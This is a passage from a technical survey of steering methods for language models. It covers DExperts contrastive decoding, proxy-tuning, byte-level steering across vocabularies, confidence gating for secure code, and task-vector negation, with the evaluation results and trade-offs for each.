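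The perplexity rise may still reflect some real damage. The reported figure is a mean, which a few very bad outputs can raise considerably. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's perplexity of 142 in the sentiment experiment to occasional degenerate outputs. If the contrast spoiled one continuation in fifty, the mean could rise noticeably, but raters would see only about five spoiled texts in 240 pairs. The paper doesn't report the distribution of perplexities, which would show whether this happened.

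Ratings of short texts can also miss a general decline in a model. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on web text from which they had removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.05. Its ability to predict ordinary web text dropped to about that of a model a third of its size. Yet raters found its continuations almost as good as the unfiltered model's, with differences of at most 1% for comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, and at most 4% for grammar.

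DExperts leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the model can't have lost ability in the same way, but the human evaluation has the same limitation because twenty tokens is only about one sentence. The ratings suggest that a typical steered sentence reads as well as an unsteered one. They can't show whether a steered page keeps to its argument, or whether small shifts in word choice add up over several paragraphs.

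Short samples also distort the toxicity scores. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge toxicity, and that a hard cut-off can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier flags as toxic. When they used longer samples without incomplete sentences, the methods ranked much the same, and automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

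More troublingly, Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective becomes less reliable as detoxification gets stronger. They asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification most of these were false alarms. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The real toxicity left in DExperts' output may therefore be lower than 0.128 suggests. But because of the same error, a method can lower its score by avoiding any mention of certain groups, which is itself a harm.

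### Text by and about minorities

Two studies from 2021 tested whether detoxified models get worse at modelling such text, but neither included DExperts. Xu and colleagues tested PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and retraining on non-toxic text, all with GPT-2 Medium. Welbl and colleagues tested training-data filtering, output filtering and PPLM with their own 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Both studies found larger losses on text by or about minorities. GeDi provides the clearest evidence that steering strength matters. Before steering, GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on tweets in African-American English was about three times its perplexity on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. After prompts in African-American English, every detoxified model, including GeDi, tended to change the subject, and crowdworkers also rated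 fluency and style lower.

Welbl and colleagues found something similar using Wikipedia sentences about people. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 (loss is the logarithm of perplexity). After they filtered the training data, the model predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Detoxification can therefore create a bias that the original model didn't have.

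Automatic scores were also misleading when comparing dialects. When the unfiltered model was prompted with tweets, Perspective gave it a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters saw hardly any difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

Perplexity can miss such harm completely. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most

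−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is about 0.014, too little for anyone to notice. A filter that rejected every text mentioning a female actor would still satisfy the bound, provided it accepted a quarter of texts overall. A large increase in perplexity on a group's text is thus good evidence of harm, but a small one is poor evidence of its absence.

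DExperts very probably learned the same bias from its labels. If mislabelled comments made words typical of African-American English twice as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert, the contrast would cut their weight to a quarter at α = 2, whatever the sentence was about. Using an expert from the same domain doesn't help, because the mislabelling itself makes the two sets of comments differ. GeDi's example suggests that a higher α would make the bias worse.

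Liu and colleagues' human ratings don't measure this effect on minority dialects, because the crowdworkers judged continuations of general web prompts. Measuring it would take prompts written in those dialects and, ideally, raters who speak them.

### The trade-off on newer models

Later comparisons on larger models find the same trade-off, often a less favourable one than in 2021. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested the anti-expert-only version of DExperts on four models, with anti-experts fine-tuned on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They took their prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups whose toxicity is mostly implicit. *Detoxification for LLM* used almost the same protocol a year later and got very similar numbers for DExperts, so it probably used the same version. The table shows the results from *Detoxification for LLM*, with toxicity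 measured by Detoxify and perplexity by LLaMA2-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Base model | Toxicity probability, before and after | Output perplexity, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.48 | 17.53 → 18.12 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.45 | 7.46 → 10.57 | 40.9% → 37.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.60 | 16.67 → 26.71 | 34.1% → 35.6% |
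| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.29 | 10.72 → 28.19 | 39.3% → 36.8% |

Falcon-7B was the only model whose toxicity fell by half, and its perplexity nearly tripled. MMLU scores rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, and none of these models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

These results don't show that the full method has stopped working, since they leave out the expert, which accounted for much of the saved fluency in 2021, and use more hostile prompts. The strength also differs from row to row. Lu and colleagues tuned it for each model, looking for the lowest toxicity at a perplexity no more than 10% above that of their own method. Such tuning is hard to avoid because the same strength can affect models differently. At α = 1.8, perplexity rose to 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but only to 25.92 on OPT-6.7B, although the two started from almost the same value.

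Lu and colleagues' own method uses the contrast to write training data. They sample text from GPT-2 XL with a toxic copy as the anti-expert, then fine-tune other models on it, which removes the need for a shared vocabulary. On LLaMA2-7B, toxicity probability fell from 0.58 to 0.29, compared with 0.45 for DExperts. Output perplexity also fell, from 8.56 to 7.70, but this doesn't show that the text improved, because repetitive text is easy to predict and Dist-3, a measure of variety, dropped from 0.45 to 0.27. DExperts kept most of the original variety by this measure, at 0.41.

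Saglam and Kalogerias also tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, but under different conditions, and found a much weaker effect. They used 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, and sampled three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1. They reran every method instead of copying old scores because Pozzobon and colleagues had shown that Perspective's toxicity scores change over time. With its default settings, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 0.639 to 0.562. Perplexity rose slightly, from 4.13 to 4.18.

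The low temperature probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and counted the most toxic of 25 continuations. That continuation often depends on a fairly unlikely word, and the contrast is good at making such words rarer. At a temperature of 0.1, the program almost always picks the token with the highest score, so steering has little effect unless it changes which token scores highest.

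Another method that adjusts logits shows the same pattern. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SASA, which favours tokens that keep the model's internal representation of the text away from a region associated with toxicity. In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests on the same prompts, SASA at its strongest setting for GPT-2 reduced the toxic share from 0.991 to 0.443 at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt. At a temperature of 0.1, with three continuations per prompt, it reduced the share only from 0.639 to 0.621.

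However, at least one method of this kind still works at low temperature. RAD, which raises or lowers the scores of likely tokens according to a reward model, brought the share down to 0.046 at a temperature of 0.1, with a perplexity of 7.21. A stronger contrast might also have changed more of the top choices, with a greater loss of fluency, but Saglam and Kalogerias didn't vary α.

They also left DExperts out of their tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because they said its implementation was too closely tied to GPT-2. The formula doesn't require GPT-2, but using it with a different vocabulary means training new experts. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) ran DExperts on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, mostly to control style, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

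It worked fairly well on politeness. With Llama 3.1 8B, 68.8% of outputs had the requested level (polite, neutral or impolite), compared with 56.7% for a plain instruction in the prompt. Perplexity was also lower, at 15.62 against 18.58. An and colleagues' own method, which also alters logits but does so by adding a fixed bonus to likely tokens that are typical of the target style, reached 77.2%, but its text was less predictable, with a perplexity of 25.92.

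DExperts failed at rewriting text to an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. It got 35.1% right with the larger model, and its chance-corrected agreement with the requested levels was zero. A single contrast gives two directions, and it isn't obvious which one corresponds to "intermediate". Reading level depends on sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and a method that reweights one token at a time may have little control over structure.

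In An and colleagues' toxicity test, each method had to produce toxic or non-toxic text on request, so the test measures control in both directions, not just detoxification. DExperts matched the request 76.9% of the time, close to the 78.3% for An and colleagues' own method. It had the higher F1 score (0.585 against 0.552), which penalises both missed cases and false positives.

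## Can small experts steer a much larger model?

The DExperts formula uses only next-token logits from the base model, so the expert and anti-expert don't have to match its size, and the operator doesn't need its weights. In principle, an operator could cheaply train two small models and use them to steer a large one that another company keeps on its own servers.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used experts built on GPT-2 Large to steer GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface (an API). For each token, the API returned only the log probabilities of the 100 most likely candidates. Log probabilities work as well as logits in the formula, and the limit of 100 acts as top-k truncation. GPT-3 shared GPT-2's vocabulary, so the experts fitted it without changes. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same level as with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The paper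 reports no perplexity or human ratings for this test, so the effect on fluency is unknown. The test shows that steering works without access to the base model's weights. It isn't evidence about a large gap in size, because Ada was the smallest GPT-3 model on offer.

The same paper's GPT-2 experiments give better evidence on size. A pair built on GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) steered GPT-2 Large (774 million) to a toxicity probability of 0.118, slightly below the large pair's 0.128. Output perplexity was higher with the small pair, at 38.20 against 32.41. Training the small anti-expert took 18 minutes, compared with 97 for the large one.

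### Proxy-tuning

Alisa Liu, the first author of the DExperts paper, later applied the formula to a more ambitious goal, turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. Developers normally do this by fine-tuning the large model on instructions and human feedback. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tuned a small model instead and transferred the change to the large one:

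1. Take a small model in two versions, one fine-tuned and one untuned. The tuned version is the expert and the untuned one is the anti-expert.
2. At each token, run both versions and the large base model on the text so far.
3. Subtract the untuned version's logits from the tuned version's, and add the difference to the large model's logits.
4. Choose the next token from the result as usual.

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. The "anti-expert" is unusual because nobody trained it on bad text. The difference in logits therefore reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, including tone, answer format and the tendency to refuse some requests.

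The main experiment used Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat version, and the anti-expert was the 7-billion-parameter base version. Together they steered the base versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had also released chat versions at those sizes, so the steered models could be compared with directly tuned ones. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

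| Test | 70B, untuned | 7B expert by itself | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses (ToxiGen) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Answers both true and informative (TruthfulQA) | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers (TruthfulQA) | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Correct school mathematics answers (GSM) | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
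| Wins against a reference model's answers (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

In the toxicity test, each prompt asked the model to complete a list of hateful sentences about one of 14 groups. The untuned model usually added another hateful sentence. In the paper's example, the proxy-tuned model refused and objected to the list. In the 2021 work, steering instead replaced a toxic continuation with a harmless one. The small expert also scored zero for toxicity by itself, so the result shows that its behaviour transfers to a model ten times its size, but not that the larger model adds anything.

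Averaged across the five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 70B, and 91% at 13B. The results varied widely between tests. Based on the figures in the table, proxy-tuning closed about half of the gap in mathematics, while on open-ended truthfulness it improved the score by a fifth more than direct tuning did.

The comparison with the untuned model is also somewhat unfair. On TruthfulQA, the chat expert received a system message asking for honest answers and no false information, while the base model and the anti-expert did not. Liu, Han and colleagues say this message dramatically improves the chat models' results. The difference in logits between the expert and the anti-expert therefore reflects the message as well as fine-tuning. The directly tuned model received the same message, so comparing it with the steered model is fairer.

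### Does steering preserve knowledge better than tuning?

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When the 70B model answered them in its own words, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned ones. Slightly fewer of the proxy-tuned answers were informative (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu, Han and colleagues infer that steering at decoding time may preserve knowledge that a model can lose when direct tuning changes its weights.

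Their analysis of individual tokens gives this some support. In worked equations, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, but by only 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, many of the words whose probability rose most were stylistic, such as "common" in "is a common myth". The steering seems to have changed how the model answers more than which facts it can produce.

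Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and used it to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. They combined large base models with the changes learned by small fine-tuned ones, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. When they instead combined small base models with the changes learned by large fine-tuned ones, the gains were mostly in helpfulness. This fits the idea that the facts come mainly from the large model's pre-training.

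However, neither result shows that steering preserves knowledge better than tuning. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the directly tuned 70B model scored nine points higher than the proxy-tuned one. The open-ended version gives higher scores to answers that challenge the question, a style that proxy-tuning strengthened.

A trivia test is more informative, because Liu, Han and colleagues trained all the models on the same questions. The proxy-tuned 70B model answered 62.7% correctly and the fully tuned one 63.1%. LoRA, a lighter form of tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, reached 75.3%. Full tuning may well have made the model lose some knowledge, but changing the weights lightly with LoRA worked much better than proxy-tuning. However, training the 70B model with LoRA took 459 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 30 hours for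 fully tuning the 7B expert.

### When the large model adds little

Programming was the weakest case. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model specialised in Python as the expert. By itself, it solved 53.6% of the problems in DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks. Steering the 70B model with it gave 50.6%, so using the small expert alone would have been better. Tuning the 70B model directly gave 67.6%.

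The formula can be rearranged to show what went wrong:

z_expert + (z_large − z_small)

Here z_large and z_small are the logits of the two untuned models. Proxy-tuning starts from the expert and adds whatever the large model gained from its size. For general questions, that gain is mostly useful knowledge. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that general pre-training at a larger scale adds little to a specialist model.

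Part of the problem may be that the expert learns to give good answers alone, but the operator then uses it to correct the large model. *CPT* (2024), short for Consistent Proxy Tuning, identifies this mismatch and puts the large model's logits into the training loss, so that training improves the combined prediction. But training then requires constant queries to the large model.

To reduce the number of queries, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, queried the large model on about 1% of the training examples. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a method that predicts values along with their uncertainty, to estimate the large model's logits on the rest. When the uncertainty was high, they queried the large model instead. Average accuracy on their language benchmarks rose from 55.92% for the untuned models to 86.85%,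 with 1.38% of the API calls that CPT needs. They measured task accuracy, so it remains open whether the same training would remove more toxicity.

### What the operator needs from an API

GPT-3.5 was harder than Ada to steer without access to its weights. Its API returned only the five likeliest tokens and could not continue a half-finished answer, so Liu, Han and colleagues could steer just one token per question. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the scores of the four answer letters. Their expert was a 7B Llama 2 model trained on articles retrieved for those questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert alone scored only 37.2%.

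The gain is small but statistically significant, and it shows that a weak model can improve a stronger one. But steering a whole answer requires an API that returns scores for many candidate tokens and lets the operator send each chosen token back before requesting the next. Without both, the method is unusable for ordinary text.

### Models with different vocabularies

The experts must share the base model's vocabulary, so they mostly have to come from the same model family. If one model treats "steering" as a single token and another splits it into "steer" and "ing", there is no pair of logits to subtract.

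Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove the restriction by predicting bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter is one byte and a Chinese character usually three. There are only 256 possible bytes, the same for every model.

Converting token probabilities into byte probabilities is difficult when the text so far ends partway through a word that is usually a single token. Suppose the text is "Hello wor". The obvious next letter is "l", but OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. "World" was nearly always a single token in its training data, so "wor" followed by "ld" almost never appeared. The method avoids this problem by going back to "Hello" and also considering the token for the whole word. More generally, it finds all the token sequences that the tokenizer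 could produce and that begin with the text so far, then adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte. Most of the text can be split into tokens in only one way, so the alternatives are few and all lie near the end.

The DExperts formula works as before once every model is converted to work on bytes. Hayase and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, which has a different developer and vocabulary from Llama.

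| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B expert by itself | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval 2, win rate) | 0.88% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The steered model beat both of the others on mathematics and exam questions. Untuned Llama's exam score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, probably because a raw model handles the requested answer format badly, so much of the exam gain may come from knowledge it already had. The steered model only equalled its small expert at following instructions. Hayase and colleagues didn't test toxicity.

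Byte-level generation is slow because the model runs once for every byte instead of once for every token. Without any experts, Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes of text this way, compared with 2.85 seconds token by token. The software supports the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and many other open models, but not those of Gemma 3 or Kimi K2.

### The cost of running three models

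All three models have to stay in memory, which isn't necessary with a weight edit or with the prompt instruction in An and colleagues' comparison. Running them also takes time. Liu and colleagues timed DExperts on one graphics processor in 2021, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and continuations of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.094 | 1.0 |
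| Pair built on GPT-2 Small | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| Pair built on GPT-2 Medium | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| Anti-expert only (GPT-2 Large) | 0.248 | 2.6 |
| Pair built on GPT-2 Large | 0.334 | 3.6 |

The paper's text describes the slowdown as two to three times, which is right for the smaller pairs but too low for the large one. The small pair was also slightly better at preventing toxicity, so there was little reason to use the large one except its lower perplexity.

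The small models add proportionally less memory and generation time as the base model grows. Two 7B models add 20% to the weights in memory for a 70B model, but more than double them for a 13B model. In Liu, Han and colleagues' timings, proxy-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned model at 70B and 2.4 times as long at 13B. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time on three processors took about as long as a single tuned model, but used three times the hardware.

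Speculative decoding also reduces the delay. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the full combination checks them together and keeps those that pass. Mitchell and colleagues found that the combination rarely needed to correct the small model, and the technique made sampling nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the output distribution.

Proxy-tuning changed the base model's top choice at just 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test, so steering only at those positions would save more. The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens didn't work well because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition once the steering stopped.

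### When the expert is unsure

A ratio of two probabilities doesn't show how confident either model is. If the expert gives a token 0.6 and the anti-expert gives it 0.3, the ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 if the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001. But with probabilities that low, the expert may be spreading its probability over hundreds of tokens, as models often do on text unlike their training data. The ratio may then be mostly noise, yet it changes the token's weight just as much.

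Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, studied this problem in code generation, where a small expert trained on secure code steers a larger model away from security flaws. They built on an existing method called CoSec+, which has no anti-expert and doesn't add logits. Instead, it samples a token from the expert and keeps it if

B / S > 0.3

where B is the base model's probability for that token and S is the expert's. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

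Perversely, this rule accepts a token sampled from the expert more easily when the expert gave it a lower probability. Suppose the base model gives the token a probability of 0.02. If the expert gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.04 and CoSec+ rejects the token. If the expert gives it 0.01, the ratio is 2 and CoSec+ keeps it.

CoGATE adds a check before this comparison. If the expert's confidence is below a threshold, the program ignores the expert for that token and samples from the base model. Hu and colleagues tested two measures of confidence. The simpler one is the probability of the expert's likeliest token. The other is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

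1 − H(S) / log |V|

H(S) is the entropy of the expert's distribution and |V| is the vocabulary size. The result is 0 when every token is equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. Both measures use logits that the expert has already computed, so the check adds almost no time.

The main test was CWEval, which counts a program as a success only if it works and avoids the security flaw being tested. The expert's security training had not covered these kinds of flaws. The table gives success rates with ten attempts per task.

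| Base model | Unsteered | CoSec+ | CoGATE, top probability | CoGATE, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 27.5% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 33.1% |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| StarCoder 1B | 27.9% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| StarCoder 7B | 29.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

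The entropy version beat CoSec+ on all six models, but by less than three points on four of them. Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise this same score on held-out development data, which favours their method somewhat. Results on other tests were less consistent. On a separate security test, StarCoder 1B's share of secure programs was 37.7% with the entropy version, compared with 56.4% with CoSec+ and 40.9% unsteered. On a test of whether code works at the first attempt, StarCoder 7B fell from 19.5% unsteered to 15.2%.

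The temperature experiments support the explanation more directly. A higher temperature flattens the expert's distribution, so CoSec+ should keep more bad tokens. At a temperature of 1, CoSec+ scored 24.6% on DeepSeek-Coder, worse than the 26.4% without steering, while the version with the entropy check scored 33.7%. The entropy check made much less difference at 0.4, where the expert's distribution is sharp.

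DExperts is less exposed to this failure because equally flat expert and anti-expert distributions cancel. Accidental differences between small probabilities can still distort the result. A natural remedy would be to set α to zero whenever the expert gives no word a high probability. Hu and colleagues didn't test that, and it might not suit ordinary prose. After "he grabbed", even a good expert spreads its probability over many words, so a strict threshold would turn off the steering just when the next word determines whether the sentence becomes violent.

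## What does subtracting a task vector do to a model?

Task-vector negation avoids the cost of running an expert and an anti-expert, because all the steering happens before generation starts. The developer calculates the task vector from a copy fine-tuned on the unwanted behaviour, then subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

θ_new = θ − λτ

Here θ stands for the weights before the edit, which are usually those of the base model, θ_pre.

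If a model has only two weights, 1.0 and 0.5, and fine-tuning on toxic comments changes them to 1.2 and 0.1, the task vector is (0.2, −0.4). With λ = 0.5, the developer subtracts half of it, (0.1, −0.2), from the original weights and gets (0.9, 0.7). The subtraction moves each weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

This doesn't undo any training, since the base model never went through the toxic fine-tuning. Substituting τ into the edit gives

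θ_new = (1 + λ)θ_pre − λθ_ft

which is a point on the straight line through the two models, beyond the base model and away from the toxic copy. Negation is a bet that if moving one way along this line makes the model more toxic, moving the other way makes it less toxic. No training run ever visited that point, so only testing can show whether the model there is any good.

### Same architecture, same starting point

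The subtraction matches weights by position, so a vector from GPT-2 Small can't be subtracted from GPT-2 Large. Two small models can steer a large one during decoding, but negation requires fine-tuning the large model itself.

Having the same architecture isn't enough. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges a model's weights without changing its outputs. Two models trained from different random starting points are therefore likely to use the same position for different purposes. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep its arrangement. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the shared pre-trained model as a common reference frame and each task vector as a displacement within it. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) likewise treats fine-tuned versions of one base model as the most favourable case for weight arithmetic,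 because moving a vector between different models has drawbacks of its own.

The edited model is the same size as the original, so it takes no extra compute to run. The extra work is in fine-tuning and searching for λ beforehand, since each candidate value produces a separate model to test. Ilharco and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 1 in their 2022 experiment on GPT-2.

### The GPT-2 experiment

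Ilharco and colleagues made the toxic task vector by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large for five passes over comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then had each model continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times, because this opening made toxic text more likely.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Control perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
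| Unedited | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Negation reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8. A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer changed nothing, so the effect comes from the direction of the edit and not from disturbing the weights.

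Fine-tuning on comments with scores below 0.2 was somewhat worse on both measures. The difference in toxicity was only ten texts in a thousand, about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

Gradient ascent, which reverses the training objective, eliminated toxic outputs only by destroying the model's language ability. The average toxicity score of 0.45 suggests that the classifier could not meaningfully classify the resulting text. The comparison is rather harsh on gradient ascent, which was applied in full, whereas negation used a tuned λ. On image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that moving only part of the way from the original model to the gradient-ascent model gave a better trade-off than negation, but they reported no such test for GPT-2.

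Negation worked less well on smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% with GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% with GPT-2 Small. Subtracting a random vector from GPT-2 Small lowered it to 3.2%, and the difference between 32 toxic texts with the random vector and 25 with negation is well within chance. The original evidence for negation on text therefore comes mainly from the two larger models. Plain subtraction can do more damage to newer models than it did to these.

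Ilharco and colleagues also tested prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Toxicity fell as λ increased, with little change in GPT-2 Large's control perplexity, but the 1,200 most provocative prompts still produced a lot of toxicity.

### What image classifiers add

The same paper has more extensive results on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Ilharco and colleagues made a task vector for each of eight datasets, such as traffic signs and satellite photographs. They subtracted one vector at a time, using the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. For the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the targeted datasets fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

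The drop in accuracy varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8% on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the edited model must still be able to tell digits apart to some extent to be wrong so consistently. Subtracting a vector can therefore push a model towards wrong answers instead of removing its ability to distinguish them from right ones.

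Negation generally worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy the most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes little when the model already does something well, so the vector's direction is less clear. They consider negation a poor choice for behaviour that a model already shows strongly, and recommend adding a scaled gradient-ascent vector instead. GPT-2 was a favourable case for negation because fine-tuning on toxic text increased the toxic share of its output twelvefold.

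### The link with anti-expert decoding

Negation and anti-expert decoding look very different, but for small changes in the weights they are almost the same operation. Let z be the base model's logits for some text, z_ft the fine-tuned model's logits, and s the distance moved along τ. If the logits change in a straight line, then

z(θ_pre + sτ) ≈ z + s·d

where d is the change in logits for one whole task vector. At s = 1 the model is the fine-tuned one, so d ≈ z_ft − z. Negation sets s = −λ, which gives

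z_new ≈ z − λ(z_ft − z) = (1 + λ)z − λz_ft

This is the rule for steering with the anti-expert alone, with λ in place of α and the fine-tuned model as the anti-expert.

*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule above to combinations of several fine-tuned models. To first order, the coefficients that mix the task vectors also mix the log ratios between each fine-tuned model's probabilities and the base model's. That rule is the case of a single model with the coefficient −λ. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) also shows that combining weights is equivalent to combining output scores if the models are linear, and it cites DExperts as a precedent for combining scores. Both papers are about adding abilities, but the algebra is the same for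 a negative coefficient.

In the earlier three-token example, the base model gives the toxic token a probability of 0.2 and the anti-expert gives it 0.5. The straight-line formula predicts that negation lowers this probability to about 0.11 at λ = 0.5 and 0.06 at λ = 1, the largest value Ilharco and colleagues tried.

Negation should also share the weaknesses of the anti-expert-only rule, such as steering the model away from the style of online comments as well as their toxicity. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also includes the weight equivalent of an expert. It subtracts the weight changes of one fine-tune from those of an opposite fine-tune, and applies the difference to sycophancy. By the same derivation, the resulting model's logits approximate those of the full expert and anti-expert rule.

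DExperts uses the base model's probabilities to truncate the candidate list before applying the contrast. Task-vector negation loses this safeguard because the edited model has no separate base distribution. The sampler can only truncate after the edit, when a nonsense token may already have gained probability. Suppose the base model gives such a token a probability of 0.001 and the toxic copy gives it 0.00001. If we add this token to the three-token example, its probability under the straight-line formula is about 0.9% at λ = 0.5, 7% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 2. This is another reason to keep λ small.

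### Where the straight line fails

A neural network multiplies the weights of one layer by the outputs of the layer before, so its output generally doesn't change in a straight line as λ increases. The two-weight example behaves this way if its output is the product of its weights. The output is then 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, a drop of 0.38. At λ = 0.5, the straight-line rule predicts an increase of half that amount, to 0.69, but the actual output is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. At λ = 2 the prediction is 1.26 and the actual output is 0.78, and at λ = 5 the prediction is 2.4 and the actual output is zero.

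Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, which gives some reason to expect the rule to work at small distances. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its straight-line approximation when training penalizes moving away from the original weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) examined 14 language tasks to find out when, and to what extent, fine-tuning behaves this way.

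Liu, Zhuang and colleagues measured the fit on SmolLM3-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They added the task vectors of three specialist models, in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and multiplied the sum by a single coefficient. They compared the resulting changes in log probability with the predicted ones over 38 million tokens. At a coefficient of 0.75, the prediction explained 93.5% of the variance. At 1.5 it explained only 55.7%, and the merged model's average score also dropped sharply. The test covered addition, not negation, which moves the weights in the opposite direction. It also allowed the prediction to be rescaled, so a good fit shows that the right tokens rise and fall in the right proportions, but not necessarily by the predicted amounts.

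Ilharco and colleagues made a similar comparison with image classifiers, between averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and averaging their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99. But averaging gives weights that lie between those of the two models, while negation moves the weights outside the range covered in training.

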